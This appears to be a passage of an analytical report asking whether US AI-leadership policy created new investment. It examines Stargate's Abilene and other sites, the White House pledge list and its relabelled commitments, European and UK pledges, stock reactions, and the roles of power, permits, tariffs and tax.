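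Both the name and the idea predated the event. In March 2024, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* relayed a report that the two companies were planning a supercomputer called Stargate for 2028. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was also well under way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record based on satellite images and company filings, dates the first land clearing to May 2024. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, began a building there in June, and state records described by Construction Equipment Guide listed Oracle as its occupant. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the event was more about adding the White House's name than about Trump "playing a real role".

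Some evidence suggests that politics mattered to the larger plan. BeBeez, a business news site, reports that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to back a $100 billion site, but talks failed in 2024 as Microsoft grew cautious about its spending. According to BeBeez, Trump's election then gave OpenAI a chance to revive the project with other partners, encouraged by his promise to cut regulation. If so, expected deregulation may have helped OpenAI turn an abandoned idea into a firm plan. That would be an effect of the election and the promised deregulation, not of the order, which Trump signed after OpenAI had found its partners.

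*The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that the government did not subsidise Stargate. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a Bloomberg report, lists the first commitments as $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank, and $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. These total $52 billion, about a tenth of the headline sum. The partners expected to borrow much of the rest and raise money site by site.

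Lenders did not treat the White House event as a guarantee. Banks spent more than six months trying to sell on $38 billion of debt for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, and had to accept a discount (Kimani, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*). In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one step above junk because of its data-centre spending. Oracle raised another $20 billion that November, about half from share sales and half from borrowing, and then said its contract with OpenAI was fully funded (UA.News, *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*).

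The partners have built a data centre at Abilene, but it is a small part of what they announced. By September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of its eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for computing. Epoch AI estimates that all eight were running by 1 November and that the site's capital cost was $31.2 billion. That is about 6% of the announced $500 billion, 22 months into a four-year plan, although the partners have also spent money at unfinished sites.

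Estimates like this can be wrong, even with good satellite images. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged from the outside that four Abilene buildings were working. Within days, a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and Epoch AI halved its figure, according to its *Changelog*.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites, which should have more than 9 gigawatts of capacity when complete. Work at the six sites other than Abilene began between mid-2025 and early 2026, after Stargate was announced at the White House. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, all seven would cost roughly $240 billion, about half the announced $500 billion. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its planned sites already represented more than $400 billion of investment, so it probably counted other costs or expected to buy more expensive equipment.

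The later sites are more likely than Abilene to be new investment, but their dates don't show that a national target caused them. OpenAI's need for computing power was growing fast, and it was still seeking more in August 2026, when it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

A single company's plans can reveal little about national investment. OpenAI had intended to expand the Abilene data centre to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. Someone tracking only OpenAI would record a cancelled expansion, but the country may have ended up with both data centres.

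### The White House's list of pledges

The White House keeps a running list of investments called "The Trump Effect". It totalled $2.6 trillion in July 2025, $9.6 trillion that November and $11.3 trillion in October 2026. The latest version has 17 technology and AI commitments worth $3.07 trillion, according to Financial Express' *From oil to steel* (2026). The White House's *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026) credits the president's economic policies for the investments and says the money is cementing American dominance in AI.

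Reuters' *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment, WH lists just $2.6 tn* (2025) reviewed the July 2025 version of the White House's investment list. It found that more than $1.3 trillion, just under half of the total, began under President Biden or was routine spending that companies had repackaged.

In February 2025, Apple promised to invest $500 billion in the United States and hire 20,000 people. It had promised $430 billion and 20,000 jobs in 2021, and $350 billion and 20,000 jobs in 2018. Three analysts told Reuters that the $500 billion was about what they would expect Apple to spend anyway. The chipmaker Micron's pledge was partly new. It is listed at $200 billion, but CBS News (2025) found that the company had already announced $120 billion of that in 2022.

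A White House spokesman replied that the companies had made their final decisions under Trump and that his leadership had turned discussions into firm commitments. This is reasonable in principle, because a company can spend years discussing a factory and never build it. But Reuters often couldn't establish what part Trump or his policies had played, and some projects on the list had secured state or local incentives before he took office.

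The totals also mix different kinds of promises. Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Jacobson and Karmia's *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments* (2025), judged that $7 trillion of the $9.6 trillion was in real investment pledges. The rest included plans to buy natural gas or expand trade. More than 80% of the private companies' share was related to AI.

AI projects are especially easy to count more than once. If SoftBank paid for a Stargate building and Oracle filled it with Nvidia's chips, SoftBank could count the whole project as its investment, Stargate could count it again, and Nvidia could include the chips in its pledge. The November 2025 list included a $500 billion pledge from Stargate and another from Nvidia, and Bloomberg could not tell how much the pledges overlapped.

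Some of the investment figures companies announce may reflect the political occasion more than their budgets. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump he hadn't been sure which number he wanted. Zuckerberg afterwards explained that he had been choosing between a figure for 2028 and a larger one for the end of the decade. Meta's spending is rising fast enough that $600 billion isn't absurd, but Meta needed the data centres for its own products.

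National statistics don't show business investment rising by trillions of dollars. CBS News found that American companies were on course to invest a little over $5 trillion in 2025, roughly the same as the year before. But this total is too large to be a good measure of changes in AI spending. Even if the four technology companies had spent all of their extra $160 billion in the United States, that would have been only about 3% of national business investment.

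The White House pointed to a 22% rise in business investment in the first quarter of 2025. Economists told PolitiFact that companies had been stocking up before Trump's tariffs took effect. Much of that increase was therefore probably spending brought forward from later in the year.

### Private pledges in Europe

Around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European leaders announced €150 billion in private pledges to the EU's InvestAI plan and, separately, €109 billion in private commitments to France. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the French figure as evidence of the country's ambition to be Europe's AI hub. Nearly half of the French total could come from a single Emirati project, which the French and Emirati governments valued at between €30 billion and €50 billion. Such a wide range suggests the investors had not yet settled what they would build.

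Stargate UK is a clearer case of a pledge that stalled. OpenAI announced the project with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The partners planned to start with 8,000 AI chips, possibly expanding to 31,000, with sites in the north-east of England. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming high electricity prices and uncertain regulation, and said it would resume when conditions allowed long-term investment.

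Both the British and American governments had promised AI leadership, but OpenAI kept building in Texas and stopped in England. OpenAI's explanation suggests that power prices mattered more than either government's ambitions. The company might also have wanted to save money as lenders were growing wary of Stargate, and blaming the British government would have been less embarrassing than admitting this.

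Investments like these may be new, brought forward, relocated or relabelled. The evidence is usually enough to identify old plans, but it rarely shows whether a project is new.

| Investment | Main evidence | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate's Abilene site | Builders cleared the land almost eight months before the White House event | Relabelled |
| Stargate's six other American sites | Work began after the event, as OpenAI's demand was rising | Possibly new, cause unclear |
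| OpenAI's planned expansion at Abilene | OpenAI moved the capacity elsewhere and Microsoft took the site | Relocated |
| Apple's $500 billion | Similar pledges in 2018 and 2021 | Mostly relabelled |
| Micron's $200 billion | $120 billion dates from 2022 | $120 billion relabelled, $80 billion possibly new |
| Business purchases in early 2025 | Companies stocked up before tariffs | Brought forward |
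| Stargate UK | OpenAI paused it in April 2026 | Not yet an investment |

### How share prices reacted

The day after the Stargate event, AI-related shares rose much more than the American market. This table shows their one-day changes, as reported by Opening Bell Daily (2025), minus the 0.61% rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| | Change on 22 January 2025 | Change minus the S&P 500 |
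|---|---|---|
| Arm (chip designer) | 15.9% | 15.3 points |
| Oracle | 6.8% | 6.1 points |
| Nvidia | 4.4% | 3.8 points |
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.5 points |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | 2.5% | 1.9 points |

The last column gives only a rough abnormal return. Shares in chip companies usually move more than the market, so a full event study would make some of these figures smaller.

Investors were reacting to the prospect of $500 billion in orders, so the rise in share prices is weak evidence about the value of a national target. They may not even have expected much more AI spending in total. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Jump on Trump's $500 Billion Stargate Announcement* had already been fairly confident that AI spending for 2025 was locked in, so some of the gain could reflect a belief that Oracle and Arm would win a larger share of spending that would have happened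 anyway.

A longer window would be even harder to interpret, because a study of the ten days after the event would mix the effects of Stargate, the dominance order and DeepSeek. On 27 January, three trading days after the jump, technology shares fell sharply as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model. The S&P 500 lost most of the previous week's gains that morning, according to TradeStation's *AI Lifted Stocks Last Week. Now It's Punishing Them* (2025).

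AI model releases regularly move the shares of companies exposed to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks American companies by how closely their shares had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the most and least exposed around model releases. When a leading laboratory released a model, the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points from the day before the release to the day after. For other developers' releases, the difference was about 0.3 points. Both estimates adjust for market-wide movements.

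A study of the action plan would have the same problem, because Alphabet announced its extra $10 billion of spending on the same day. Investors who bought Nvidia shares the next morning could have been responding to either piece of news.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks the amount of news about AI policy over time. Shares that tend to do well when such news increases later earned higher returns. The paper's explanation is that policy news often makes future rules clearer. Because the paper groups American executive orders with the EU's AI Act, state laws and companies' voluntary safety promises, its results suggest that investors care about AI policy but do not show that they value a government's promise to lead in AI.

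### Power, permits, tariffs and tax

Access to electricity has clearly influenced where companies build. Local utilities couldn't supply enough for the Abilene site, so Crusoe built a gas plant there. Texas's lightly regulated energy market made this easier. Companies plan to generate power from gas on at least three of Stargate's seven American sites to avoid long waits for a grid connection. A company that chose Texas over another state for this reason would be moving investment within the country, which might not change the national total.

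Scientific American reported that Trump promised at the Stargate event to make it easy for the companies to generate the electricity they needed. But he doesn't control every obstacle. At the New Mexico site, which may need up to 2.45 gigawatts of its own generation, Oracle warned the developers of delays over power and permits. Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* reports that the warning was a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from payments when events are beyond its control. In Ohio, the town of Lordstown has banned future data centres.

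A president can change federal permitting and land use more easily. Trump signed a separate order to speed up federal permits for large data centres on the same day as the action plan, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate by date. His government is also offering federal land. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced a $100 billion private project at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, with a 1.8-gigawatt data centre and its own gas power, due to be finished in 2032. If the developers would otherwise have built elsewhere, such as in Ohio, the offer of land moved the investment to Kentucky without adding to it.

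The policy of offering federal land also predates Trump's dominance order. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden told agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. A target and a practical measure can therefore come from different governments, even if the later one claims credit for both.

Tariffs gave companies a reason to promise to build factories whether or not they cared about AI leadership. Talking Points Memo's *One Year Later, Some of Trump's Trade Deals Are Real* describes Trump using aggressive tactics to get commitments from companies such as Apple and Nvidia. A chip or server maker might move production to the United States to avoid a tariff, which would raise investment there and lower it elsewhere. But Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told Reuters in July 2025 that uncertainty over tariffs was freezing investment decisions.

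Tax could have a larger effect on the timing of AI spending. On 4 July 2025, 19 days before the action plan, Trump signed a law that let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Under the old rules, a company that bought $10 billion of servers in 2025 and paid tax at 21% could deduct about 52% of the cost that year, saving about $1.1 billion in tax. Under the new law, it saves $2.1 billion. The company gives up deductions in later years, but it has an extra $1 billion to spend now.

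This matters a great deal to companies running short of cash. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A study comparing spending before and after July 2025 could easily credit the action plan with purchases that the tax law had made cheaper. The law covers many kinds of equipment, so researchers could check whether companies also bought more trucks and factory machines. If they did, the tax change would be a likelier cause than the action plan.
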